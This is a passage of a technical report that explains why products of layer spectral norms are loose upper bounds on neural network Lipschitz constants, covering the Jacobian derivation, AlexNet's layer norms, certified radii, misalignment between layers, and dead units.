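# Why products of layer spectral norms overstate the sensitivity of trained neural networks

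## Lipschitz constants and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size, but multiplying together the largest stretch factor of each layer gives an upper limit with little computation. On trained networks, this product is usually far above any sensitivity that researchers have measured, sometimes by tens of orders of magnitude.

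Much of the interest in the Lipschitz constant comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after changes so slight that a person hardly notices them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and they calculated layer norms for the image classifier AlexNet to show where such instability could arise.

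### The constant, the spectral norm and the Jacobian

Take a network f that turns an input x, say the pixel values of an image written as one long list, into a list of scores, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. With ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. "Every" includes static noise and lists of numbers that no camera would ever produce, a point that matters a good deal later on.

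The Lipschitz constant of a single matrix W is its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The top singular vectors are the unit input direction v that W stretches most and the unit output direction u in which the result points, so Wv = ‖W‖u. For instance, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples vectors along the first axis and halves those along the second. Its spectral norm is 3, no matter how rarely its inputs point along the first axis. Adding a fixed bias vector to the output doesn't change the Lipschitz constant, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

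Near almost any input x, a small change in the input changes the network's scores by approximately that change multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian J(x), which holds the derivative of each score with respect to each input coordinate. Its spectral norm, the Jacobian norm, measures how strongly the scores react to a very small change at x. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, start from the classical theorem that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs (strictly the supremum, as no single input need attain it). The reason is that, on a straight path from x to y, each small step moves the output by at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step.

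Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, handled these kinks with a generalized Jacobian, made up of the limits of nearby ordinary Jacobians and the averages of those limits. Their version also covers networks with many outputs and applies to a restricted region, such as a small ball around one image, as well as to the whole input space.

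### Deriving the product

Each layer of a plain ReLU network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias; every layer but the last then applies ReLU to each unit. The derivative of ReLU is 1 where a unit's input is positive and 0 where it is negative. This derivative is the unit's activation gate, open or closed. Write the gates of layer i along the diagonal of a matrix Dᵢ, with zeros everywhere else. For a network of k layers the chain rule then gives

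J(x) = Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

After training the weight matrices stay fixed, and x enters the formula only through the gates.

The bound follows in two steps. First, the norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms: if B stretches a vector by at most ‖B‖, and A stretches whatever arrives by at most ‖A‖, then AB cannot stretch anything by more than ‖A‖‖B‖. Second, a gate matrix keeps some coordinates and sets the others to zero, so it never lengthens a vector and its norm is at most 1. The gates therefore drop out:

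‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ ‖Wₖ₋₁‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

Nothing on the right depends on x, so the same number limits the Jacobian norm at every input and hence the Lipschitz constant. This is the product bound. (Scaman and Virmaux call their general procedure for computing such bounds AutoLip, and for plain networks it reduces to this product.)

The product bound can exceed the Lipschitz constant even in a very small network. For example, a network with a single input x can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

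The argument extends to other architectures with adjusted factors. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the constants of common activation functions as 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU. The bound for a network with GELU units therefore needs an extra factor of about 1.13 for each activation layer. A residual block adds its input to the output of the layers it skips, so its factor is 1 plus the constant of those layers. Standard dot-product attention, the core of transformers, has no finite constant over all inputs because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. An ordinary transformer therefore has no global product bound, only bounds over limited regions.

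### Which sensitivity each number limits

The literature sometimes conflates three measures of sensitivity. The Jacobian norm measures sensitivity at a single input, while the Lipschitz constant bounds it over all inputs. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use the term "effective Lipschitz constant" for an intermediate measure, the largest Jacobian norm on the data and in a neighbourhood around it, whose size is a matter of choice. The effective constant is arguably the relevant one for someone who wants to know how a classifier behaves on photographs.

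In practice researchers evaluate the Jacobian norm at a finite number of inputs, such as the training set, and keep the largest value. That is a sampled lower bound. Khromov and Singh put the quantities in order:

sampled lower bound ≤ effective constant ≤ Lipschitz constant ≤ product bound.

A sampled value of 20 proves that the true constant is at least 20, but an untested input could still give 500. A product bound of a million proves that no input gives a value above a million. The product also bounds the effective constant, but only because it bounds the global one, so it can be loose for two reasons. It may exceed the global constant, and the global constant may come from inputs far from any data.

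The looseness factor is the product bound divided by the true Lipschitz constant. The true constant is rarely available, so most published figures use a sampled lower bound instead. This makes the ratio at least as large as the real looseness factor, and possibly much larger if the sampling missed the inputs where the network is steepest.

### Computing the norm of a layer

Power iteration is the standard way to estimate the spectral norm of a dense layer with weight matrix W. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction with the largest value gradually dominates. After enough rounds, v is close to the top singular vector and ‖Wv‖ is close to the spectral norm.

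Convolutional layers are also linear, but their matrices are enormous. A layer that slides 3 × 3 filters over a 56 × 56 grid, with 64 channels in and 64 out, has 36,864 weights, but its full matrix would have about 40 billion entries, nearly all zero. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building the matrix by computing WᵀWv as the gradient, with respect to v, of half the squared length of f(v) − f(0), where f is the layer and subtracting f(0) removes the bias. Any deep learning library can compute that gradient automatically, so the same few lines of code work for both dense and convolutional layers.

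For a unit vector v, ‖Wv‖ never exceeds the true norm, so power iteration approaches the norm from below, and stopping early gives an estimate slightly too small to be a guaranteed upper bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give an error term to add to the estimate. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees that the corrected value is an upper bound only with a probability of about 0.2, but running 128 starts and keeping the largest result reduces the chance of failure to below one in 10¹².

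Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window of the grid, usually contribute a factor of 1 to the product. Szegedy and colleagues justify this by noting that the Jacobian of such a layer selects a subset of the input coordinates and discards the rest, which cannot lengthen a vector. This holds when the windows do not overlap. If they do, one input can be the maximum of several windows, and the layer then copies any change in it to several outputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the factor should be √n when up to n windows share an input. With windows three pixels wide that move two pixels at a time, n is 4 and the factor is 2. Averaging over separate 2 × 2 windows has a constant of 1/2, so a factor of 1 for that layer is valid but twice as large as necessary.

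### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Computing the product takes little more work than a few passes through the network, but computing the exact Lipschitz constant is much harder. Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP.

A special case studied by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, shows where the difficulty sits. Their network simply adds up n ReLU units, with no biases:

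f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ⋯ + ReLU(aₙ·x).

At a given x, the gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵣ whose gates are open. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these vectors can produce. The gradient reaches this length when the input is the longest sum itself, z. Every nonzero vector outside the subset must point away from z, and every nonzero vector inside it must point towards z, since otherwise adding the first or removing the second would make the sum longer. The nonzero vectors with open gates at z are therefore exactly those in the subset, so the gradient there is z.

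The remaining task is to find the subset of vectors with the longest sum. There are 2ⁿ subsets, about 10³⁰ for a hundred units, and building one up vector by vector can fail because a vector that shortens the current sum may lengthen it after others are added. In the absolute-value network above, the vectors are 1 and −1, the possible sums are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and the answer is 1. For a hundred vectors in a hundred dimensions, there is generally no comparably easy way to find the answer. The original proof by Scaman and Virmaux uses the same idea. They take a problem known to be NP-hard, maximizing a convex quadratic function over the points of a cube, and construct weight matrices so that the network's gates correspond to the cube's coordinates. A fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would then also solve the cube problem quickly.

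This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and it weakens when the input has very few dimensions, because far fewer gate patterns can then occur. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, report that for networks with three or more layers, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Later methods improve on the product but need more computation, and none can be both fast and reliably close on every network.

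### From a constant to a certified radius

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is useful for proving that an attack is impossible. The proof also requires the margin m, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the network classifies the input correctly.

Suppose a perturbation r changes the input. The list of scores then moves by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖r‖. To change the predicted class, the perturbation must close the gap between the correct class and some rival, and that gap is at least m at the outset. Let the correct score fall by a and the rival's score rise by b. These are two coordinates of the same movement, so a² + b² ≤ (L‖r‖)². Under that constraint a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 L‖r‖. As long as this stays below m, no rival can catch up. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain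 in this way the certified radius

m / (√2 L),

and no perturbation shorter than this can change the class. A sharper variant, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, also use, bounds the difference between two scores directly instead of treating all scores together.

With a margin of 2 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 1.41. For a 28 × 28 image with brightness between 0 and 1, this allows every pixel to change by almost 13 grey levels on the usual 0–255 scale. If L = 10⁶ instead, the radius is about 0.0000014. Changing one pixel by one grey level is a perturbation nearly 2,800 times as long, so the certificate covers no change that an 8-bit image file could store.

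The Lipschitz constant L means little without the margin m. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's output changes L but not the network's predictions. Multiplying all scores by ten increases both L and m tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged.

People replace L with an upper bound because the true constant is unavailable. The formula remains valid, but the certified radius shrinks by exactly the looseness factor. If the true constant in the example were 10 and the product bound 10⁶, the network would resist every perturbation shorter than 0.14, but the certificate would cover only those shorter than 0.0000014.

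## The 2013 argument from AlexNet's layer norms

Later papers usually credit the product bound to section 4.3 of *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where Szegedy and colleagues looked for the source of the adversarial examples they had just described. They posted the paper in December 2013, and the figures below come from its last version, from February 2014. They used AlexNet as their test case. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones.

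### From one layer to the whole network

An adversarial perturbation is small at the input but changes the output a lot, so the distance between the original and the perturbed image must grow somewhere in the network. Szegedy and colleagues gave each layer k a constant Lₖ, the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between any two of its inputs. The whole network can therefore multiply a distance by at most L₁L₂⋯L_K. Unlike the derivation from the Jacobian, this argument uses no derivatives and applies directly to perturbations of any size.

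A layer with weights W followed by ReLU again contributes ‖W‖, and max-pooling contributes 1. AlexNet also contains contrast-normalization layers, which scale activations down where the surrounding activity is high. Szegedy and colleagues modelled such a layer as

φ(x) = x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ

and gave its constant as ε^(−γ) for γ between 0.5 and 1. The layer is steepest at x = 0, where the denominator is smallest. With γ = 0.75, an ε of 2 gives a constant of about 0.59 and the layer shrinks all distances, while an ε of 0.0001 gives 1,000.

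To find ‖W‖ for a convolution they used the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. A convolution applies the same filters at every position, so a wave of one frequency comes out as a wave of the same frequency, with a new height and phase. At frequency ξ, a layer with C input channels and D output channels therefore acts as a small D × C matrix A(ξ), whose entries are the Fourier coefficients of the filters. Waves of different frequencies do not mix, and Parseval's formula relates the length of a signal to the heights of its waves. The norm of the layer is then the largest norm among the small matrices:

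‖W‖ = sup over ξ of ‖A(ξ)‖.

A one-dimensional filter that adds each value to its neighbour doubles a constant signal and turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. It scales all other frequencies by factors between 0 and 2, so its norm is 2.

AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so frequencies in groups of 4 × 4 = 16 become indistinguishable in the output and their contributions add up. The formula places the 16 matrices of each group side by side and rescales them for the skipped positions. With 3 colour channels and 96 filters, each combined matrix has 96 rows and 3 × 16 = 48 columns, whereas the full matrix of the layer would have about 290,000 rows and 155,000 columns.

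### The table

The table below gives the results for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues published the bound for each layer but did not multiply the bounds together. The products in the last column were calculated for this report.

| Layer | Weights | Upper bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 96 | 10 | 27.5 |
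| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 384 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 384 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Dense 1 | 9,216 to 4,096 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Dense 2 | 4,096 to 4,096 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Dense 3 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 4 | 792,792 |

The product of the layer norms is about 7.9 × 10⁵. No single norm is extreme, and eight layers with a norm of about 5.5 each would give the same product.

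The figure of 7.9 × 10⁵ is not a guaranteed bound for the complete AlexNet. It leaves out the normalization layers, which could raise or lower it depending on ε and γ. It also counts each of the three max-pooling layers as 1, although their windows overlap in a way that gives each a factor of 2 under the formula of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which raises the product to about 6.3 million. This correction would matter if the product were used as a certificate, but it makes little difference to an argument that needs only a large number.

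Szegedy and colleagues concluded from the table that instabilities can appear as early as the first convolutional layer, whose bound of 2.75 is greater than 1. This is correct as a statement about what is possible. But one layer's norm is weak evidence about the whole network, because a later layer can undo the stretching. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 1,000 and leaves a second alone, and the next layer divides the first coordinate by 1,000 and also leaves the second alone. The layers have norms of 1,000 and 1, so the product is 1,000, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged.

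The value for the first layer also varies between trained copies of the same architecture. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) applied the 2013 Fourier method to another pretrained AlexNet, one without the normalization layers, and found constants of 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1 for the five convolutional layers. The first layer of that copy therefore shortens every perturbation. Part of the difference could come from the scale of the pixel values, since a network that takes values from 0 to 255 needs first-layer weights 255 times smaller than an equivalent network that takes values from 0 to 1.

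### An explanation, a caveat and a guarantee

Szegedy and colleagues made a stronger claim before the calculation than after it. They introduced it by writing that the network's instability "can be explained" by inspecting the Lipschitz constant of each layer. After the table, they cautioned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", and added that small bounds guarantee that there are none.

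The guarantee for small bounds is sound and is equivalent to the certified radius. For an image with a margin of 10, excluding every perturbation shorter than 1 requires the product of layer norms to be at most 10/√2, or about 7.1. If eight layers had equal norms, each norm could be at most about 1.28. AlexNet's product is more than 100,000 times too large, so the guarantee cannot exclude these perturbations for AlexNet.

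If an adversarial perturbation of length 1 exists for that image, the guarantee implies that the product is above 7.1. Adversarial examples therefore exist only if the product is large relative to the margin. But a large product does not imply that adversarial examples exist, and it would have to in order to explain the instability. A network with a product of 792,792 might have a true constant of 5, in which case no perturbation of length 1 could change the class of this image.

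To show that the layer norms cause the instability, one would need evidence that actual perturbations grow by nearly the maximum factor in layer after layer. The table doesn't provide this evidence because it was calculated from the weights alone, without any images. "Can be explained" is therefore stronger than the mathematics justifies. Szegedy and colleagues may have meant the phrase only to introduce a method, and they qualified it later in the same section. They described the table as consistent with the adversarial examples they had found, which is accurate. They also wrote that it was not meant to explain why these examples carry over to networks with other hyperparameters or training sets. That transfer was one of their main findings, and the norms of a single network's layers do not account for it.

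In November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In his slides, later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he noted that the calculation gives only an upper bound. He also called the Lipschitz constant "not very persuasive as an answer" because it is a global property, not a local one. This second objection would apply even if the exact constant were known, because adversarial examples lie very close to photographs, and the network may not be steepest near them.

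### How later papers described the argument

Most papers that cite the section credit it with a weaker claim than "large norms cause adversarial examples". Balan, Singh and Zou wrote in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2017) that the 2013 paper partly attributes AlexNet's instability to its large Lipschitz bound. A year later, they wrote that the 2013 paper used the large bound of each layer to illustrate that AlexNet "could be very unstable" under small perturbations. "Could be" is accurate, because a large upper bound allows instability but doesn't prove it. They also correctly noted that a small bound for the whole network guarantees robustness, and their measurements on AlexNet were far below the product of the layer norms.

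*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) comes closer to the strong reading. It says the 2013 authors used the product of the layer constants "to explain the robustness issue in neural networks". The same sentence adds that the global constant often gives a very loose bound, so the paper reports the explanation without endorsing it. *The robust way to stack and bag* (2022) repeats the 2013 caveat almost in full, including the guarantee for small bounds.

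Other work cites the section only for the inequality. Leino and colleagues credit the section with the product bound and use it to certify predictions, where only the guarantee matters. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, call the product a standard bound, simple enough for large networks but "very conservative". *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents the product as a certified global bound that is easy to compute and typically loose.

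### Penalizing and constraining the norms

Szegedy and colleagues ended the section by proposing to penalize each layer's bound during training, which they thought might improve generalization (accuracy on new data). They did not test this. Two 2017 papers developed methods of this kind, one for generalization and the other for robustness.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, hypothesized that high sensitivity to perturbations of the input harms accuracy on test data. They derived the product bound from the Jacobian of a ReLU network and concluded that bounding each layer's spectral norm is enough to bound the Jacobian norm. This is the valid direction again. They cite the 2013 paper for adversarial examples but not for its table. Their method adds

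(λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_K‖²)

to the training loss and estimates each norm with a single round of power iteration per training step. They tested it on four combinations of network and image dataset. With batches of 4,096 images it gave the highest test accuracy on all four: a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for instance, reached 69.7%, against 67.1% with ordinary weight decay and 63.9% with no regularization. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better on two of the four.

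Yoshida and Miyato also tracked the gradient of the loss with respect to test images and found that its size rose and fell with the gap between training and test accuracy. This supports a link between sensitivity near the data and generalization. They did not compare the gradients with the product of spectral norms, so the result is not evidence about the product. They also did not measure accuracy under attack.

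For convolutional layers, they penalized the norm of the filter weights arranged as a matrix with one row per output channel, which is not the layer's true norm. For the filter that adds neighbouring values, this matrix is the single row (1, 1), with norm √2, but the convolution has norm 2. The convolution's norm is larger because neighbouring filter positions overlap, so each input value enters several outputs. With 3 × 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, the true norm can be up to three times the penalized one. Lowering the penalized norm still lowers a limit on the true norm, but the product of the penalized norms is not an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

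In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) addressed adversarial robustness. They credited the 2013 paper with the idea of regularizing spectral norms, but noted that it offered no experiment, no algorithm and no clear conclusion about convolutional layers. The last remark is a little harsh given the Fourier formula, although that formula measures a norm and does not by itself provide a way to train with it. Their argument starts from an upper limit on the harm perturbations can do. Perturbations of length up to ε can raise the expected loss by at most λΛε, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and λ that of the loss function. They wrote that this "suggests" that the Lipschitz constant can control sensitivity to adversarial examples, and they warned that the constant, which is an upper limit on how much the output can change relative to the input, "can grow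 exponentially" with depth.

Their method keeps the singular values of each hidden layer's weight matrix close to 1. After every ordinary training step, it replaces W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, where β is around 0.0003. This changes each singular value s to s(1 + β − βs²), which reduces values above 1 and increases those below 1. For convolutions, the method also rescales the output to compensate for overlapping filter positions, and in residual networks it replaces the sum of two branches with a weighted average.

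Cisse and colleagues then attacked 28-layer residual networks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction computed from the gradient of the loss. With perturbations about 1% as long as the image, the Parseval network was 81.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 55.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.6% and 44.6% for the standard network. At about 2%, the Parseval network's advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to two percentage points, and a variant that constrained the weights but kept the ordinary sums did worse than the standard network. A standard network trained on adversarial examples, with no constraint on its norms, was 86.8% accurate with 1% perturbations and 84.9% accurate with 2% perturbations.

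These results show that constraining layer norms can improve robustness to a fairly weak attack. They do not establish that large norms had made the standard networks vulnerable, because the constraint also changed other properties of the networks. For example, in a dense network trained normally on CIFAR-10, 99% of the variation in the activations of layers two to four lay in at most 1.5% of the available dimensions. With the constraint, the same share of the variation took up between 56% and 83% of the dimensions.

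## Why the product exceeds the true constant

The product bound comes from two inequalities, and both can be very loose. The first replaces the norm of a product of matrices with the product of their norms, which can be far larger. The second replaces the norm of each gate matrix with 1, even though the gates can remove much or all of a signal. Hidden biases can widen the gap further because they affect the true constant but not the product. Rescaling individual units can also widen it, by changing the product while leaving the true constant the same. Trained networks combine these effects, but very small networks can show each one separately.

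### Misaligned directions

Take two layers with the weight matrices

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10),

where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the norms multiply to 100. But W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, which has norm 1. W₁ enlarges the first coordinate tenfold and W₂ shrinks it tenfold, and the second coordinate goes through the same steps in the opposite order. Putting a ReLU after each layer doesn't help the bound, because the Jacobian then keeps or deletes each coordinate but never enlarges one. Repeating the pair five times gives a ten-layer network with a product of 10¹⁰ and a true constant of 1.

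The product is too large here because the top singular vectors of the two layers don't align. W₁ stretches vectors most along the first axis and leaves them pointing along that axis. The top input direction of W₂ is the second axis, which is perpendicular to the first, and W₂ shrinks the perturbation that W₁ amplifies most.

Scaman and Virmaux's condition for the product to be exact is that the gates carry each layer's top output direction onto the next layer's top input direction. This is very restrictive with ReLU, because a gate can only keep or delete a coordinate. The output direction therefore keeps its full length only if the gate is open at every unit where that direction has a nonzero entry. The gates then leave the direction unchanged, so it must already match the next layer's top input direction, up to sign. The same input must also satisfy this condition at every layer.

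Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, call such perfect alignment highly unlikely, even for two layers with no activation function between them. Alignment is automatic if all the singular values of a matrix are equal, because every direction is then a top direction. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that for a linear network that computes the identity, the product equals the true constant only when each weight matrix has equal singular values.

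### The factor of 1/π

Scaman and Virmaux also calculated how much a gate layer can pass when the directions on either side of it are unrelated. Let u be the top output direction of one layer and v the top input direction of the next, both of length 1 and with n entries. Suppose that the largest singular value of each matrix is so dominant that the others can be neglected. With gates g₁, …, gₙ between the two layers, the norm of the combination is

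‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ · |g₁u₁v₁ + g₂u₂v₂ + ⋯ + gₙuₙvₙ|.

The last factor is the fraction of the product that remains. If all gates are open, it equals the cosine of the angle between u and v. For random directions, about half of the terms in the sum are positive and half are negative, so they nearly cancel. With 256 units, the sum is typically about 0.05.

Closing some gates can make the sum larger. The best choice opens the gates where uᵢvᵢ is positive and closes those where it is negative (or the reverse, if that gives more). What remains is about half of the sum of all the absolute values |uᵢvᵢ|. Each entry of a random unit vector behaves like a standard Gaussian variable divided by √n, and the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π). The average of |uᵢvᵢ| is therefore 2/(πn), the n terms add up to about 2/π, and half of that is

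1/π ≈ 0.318.

By the law of large numbers, the share converges to exactly this value as the layer becomes wider.

The absolute-value network from the first section is a small example of this. Its top directions are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, so the two terms are 1/2 and −1/2. If both gates were open, the terms would cancel and the slope would be 0. With one gate open, the share is 1/2, and multiplying it by the norm product of 2 gives the true constant of 1.

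A network with K weight layers has K − 1 gate layers. If each gate layer passes at most 1/π, the product is too large by a factor of at least about π^(K−1). This factor is roughly 100 for five weight layers and 3,000 for eight, as in AlexNet. Scaman and Virmaux checked the calculation on artificial networks with 100 units per layer, random singular vectors and one singular value larger than the rest. Their refined bound, SeqLip, searches for the best gates between each pair of layers. When the other singular values were small, SeqLip fell with depth as predicted.

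The true loss can be greater still, because the best gates may not be available. Suppose the first layer has only one nonzero singular value and no biases. Its output is then always a multiple of u, so the gates can open only the units where u is positive or only those where it is negative. Neither pattern depends on v. At a width of 256, the better of the two typically passes about 0.05, compared with 0.32 for the best gates. Biases and additional singular values make more patterns possible, but they don't guarantee that the best one is among them.

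### What happens in trained networks

The calculation rests on a dominant first singular value and on independent directions. Scaman and Virmaux acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic and consider the first the more serious problem. Their theorem includes the ratio r of the second singular value to the first. For two neighbouring layers with ratios r and r′, the share that survives is at most

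√((1 − r − r′)a² + r + r′ + rr′),

where a is the best share for the top directions alone, or 1/π for random ones. If both ratios are 0.1, the limit rises from 0.32 to 0.54. Above about 0.41 it exceeds 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement over the product. The reason is that a perturbation which misses the next layer's top direction can still gain almost as much along the second or third.

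On real networks, SeqLip lowered the product by much less than the idealized calculation would suggest. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it lowered the product by a factor of 5.4, while the idealized factor, π⁹, is about 30,000. For AlexNet the factor was less than 7. The product may still be far above the true constant, since SeqLip is itself only an upper bound. But these small reductions do mean that the two assumptions fail so badly that dividing a trained network's product by π^(K−1) cannot be expected to give a valid bound.

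Scaman and Virmaux's description of the idealized setting as the best improvement one can hope for is too strong as a general statement. The diagonal matrices above lose a factor of 100 at a single gate layer because their top directions are perpendicular and have no nonzero coordinate in common, which makes them less aligned than random directions.

The top directions of adjacent layers can be far from independent. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, trained 512 five-layer ReLU networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Lee measured the overlap between each layer's top output direction and the next layer's top input direction, leaving out the first layer. Unrelated directions would give an overlap of about 0.05. With the AdamW training algorithm, the average overlap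 rose steeply until step 30,000 and stayed close to 1 from step 50,000 on.

Lee's networks also lacked a dominant singular value. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest square, and it is near 1 when one value dominates. In the AdamW networks, it averaged 6 to 7 for layers two to five. For a 256 × 256 matrix, a stable rank of 6 means that the second singular value is at least 0.14 times the first. Even with random directions, the theorem would then guarantee only that at most about 0.6 of the product survives at each gate layer.

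Lee derived a reason for the alignment under a second training method, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also shrinks the difference between the output patterns of one layer and the input patterns of the next. Units that switch on and off at different times counteract this, but the two layers align where the units carrying the strongest patterns switch together. In the networks trained with noise, one of the three layer pairs Lee examined did not align.

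An overlap of 1 removes the overstatement caused by misalignment, but the product is exact only if the gates are also open at the units that carry the shared direction. The result may not extend to larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports only slight alignment in larger models, including a transformer and an LSTM (a network that processes sequences one step at a time). This alignment appeared among the top singular vectors shortly after training began and then became more diffuse.

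Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the product for two layers "overly pessimistic" because the true constant can reach it only if the layers' strongest directions align perfectly, which they consider unlikely. They are probably right about large networks, but Lee's results show that this isn't always true. When Luo and colleagues restate the 1/π limit, they also caution that the singular vectors of real layers are not independent. How far misalignment lowers the true constant below the product depends on the network and how long it has trained, so it has to be measured in each case.

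### Units that never switch on

The second inequality replaces every gate matrix with the number 1, as if all gates were open. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the gate can never open:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The two weights are 1000 and −1000, so the product of the norms is 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, and z is 0 for every x, which makes the true constant 0. Researchers call such a unit dead. Its weights have no effect on the output, but they still count toward the spectral norm of its layer.

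In this example it is easy to see that the unit is dead, but in a deep network it can be very hard. Kuang and colleagues describe a small circuit that reads the value s of a unit in an earlier layer and computes

10⁶ · ReLU(b − a − ReLU(s − a)), with a < b.

The output is constant when s is below a, because the inner ReLU gives 0, and when s is above b, because the outer ReLU gives 0. Between a and b, the output falls by a million for every unit increase in s. The circuit's contribution to the Lipschitz constant therefore depends on whether any input puts s between a and b. Determining this requires knowing which values the earlier layers can produce, which the circuit's own weights don't show.

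Gates can matter without complete failure of this kind. Zou and colleagues estimated the effect of the ReLU gates in the convolutional parts of two trained image classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper GoogleNet. For pairs of photographs, they divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs and kept the largest ratio. They then replaced every ReLU with a function that passes its input unchanged and repeated the procedure.

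| Network | Product of layer norms | Largest ratio with ReLU | Largest ratio without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.51 × 10³ | 0.00732 | 0.0908 |
| GoogleNet | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.0484 | 1,100 |

Removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio by a factor of about 12 for AlexNet and about 23,000 for GoogleNet. The product stayed the same because it does not include the gates. Without ReLUs, the product was still about 28,000 times the largest ratio for AlexNet and nearly 10¹⁰ times for GoogleNet, so the gates explain only part of the gap in these networks. Much of the rest must arise because the layers are misaligned and because the difference between two photographs rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most.

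The test separates these causes only roughly, because max-pooling remained in place and, without ReLUs, the later layers received signals unlike any from training. Zou and colleagues name two causes of the gap. Earlier layers may be unable to produce the signal that a later layer would stretch most, and ReLU and max-pooling tend to bring signals closer together.

### Biases that shift the gates

A bias in a hidden layer, unlike one on the final output, can change the Lipschitz constant because it shifts the point at which a unit switches on. The product does not depend on the biases, so two networks with the same weights have the same product even when their biases give them different true constants.

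Kuang and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input, one output and an even number d of hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b₁) + ReLU(x + b₂) − ReLU(x + b₃) + ⋯ + ReLU(x + b_d).

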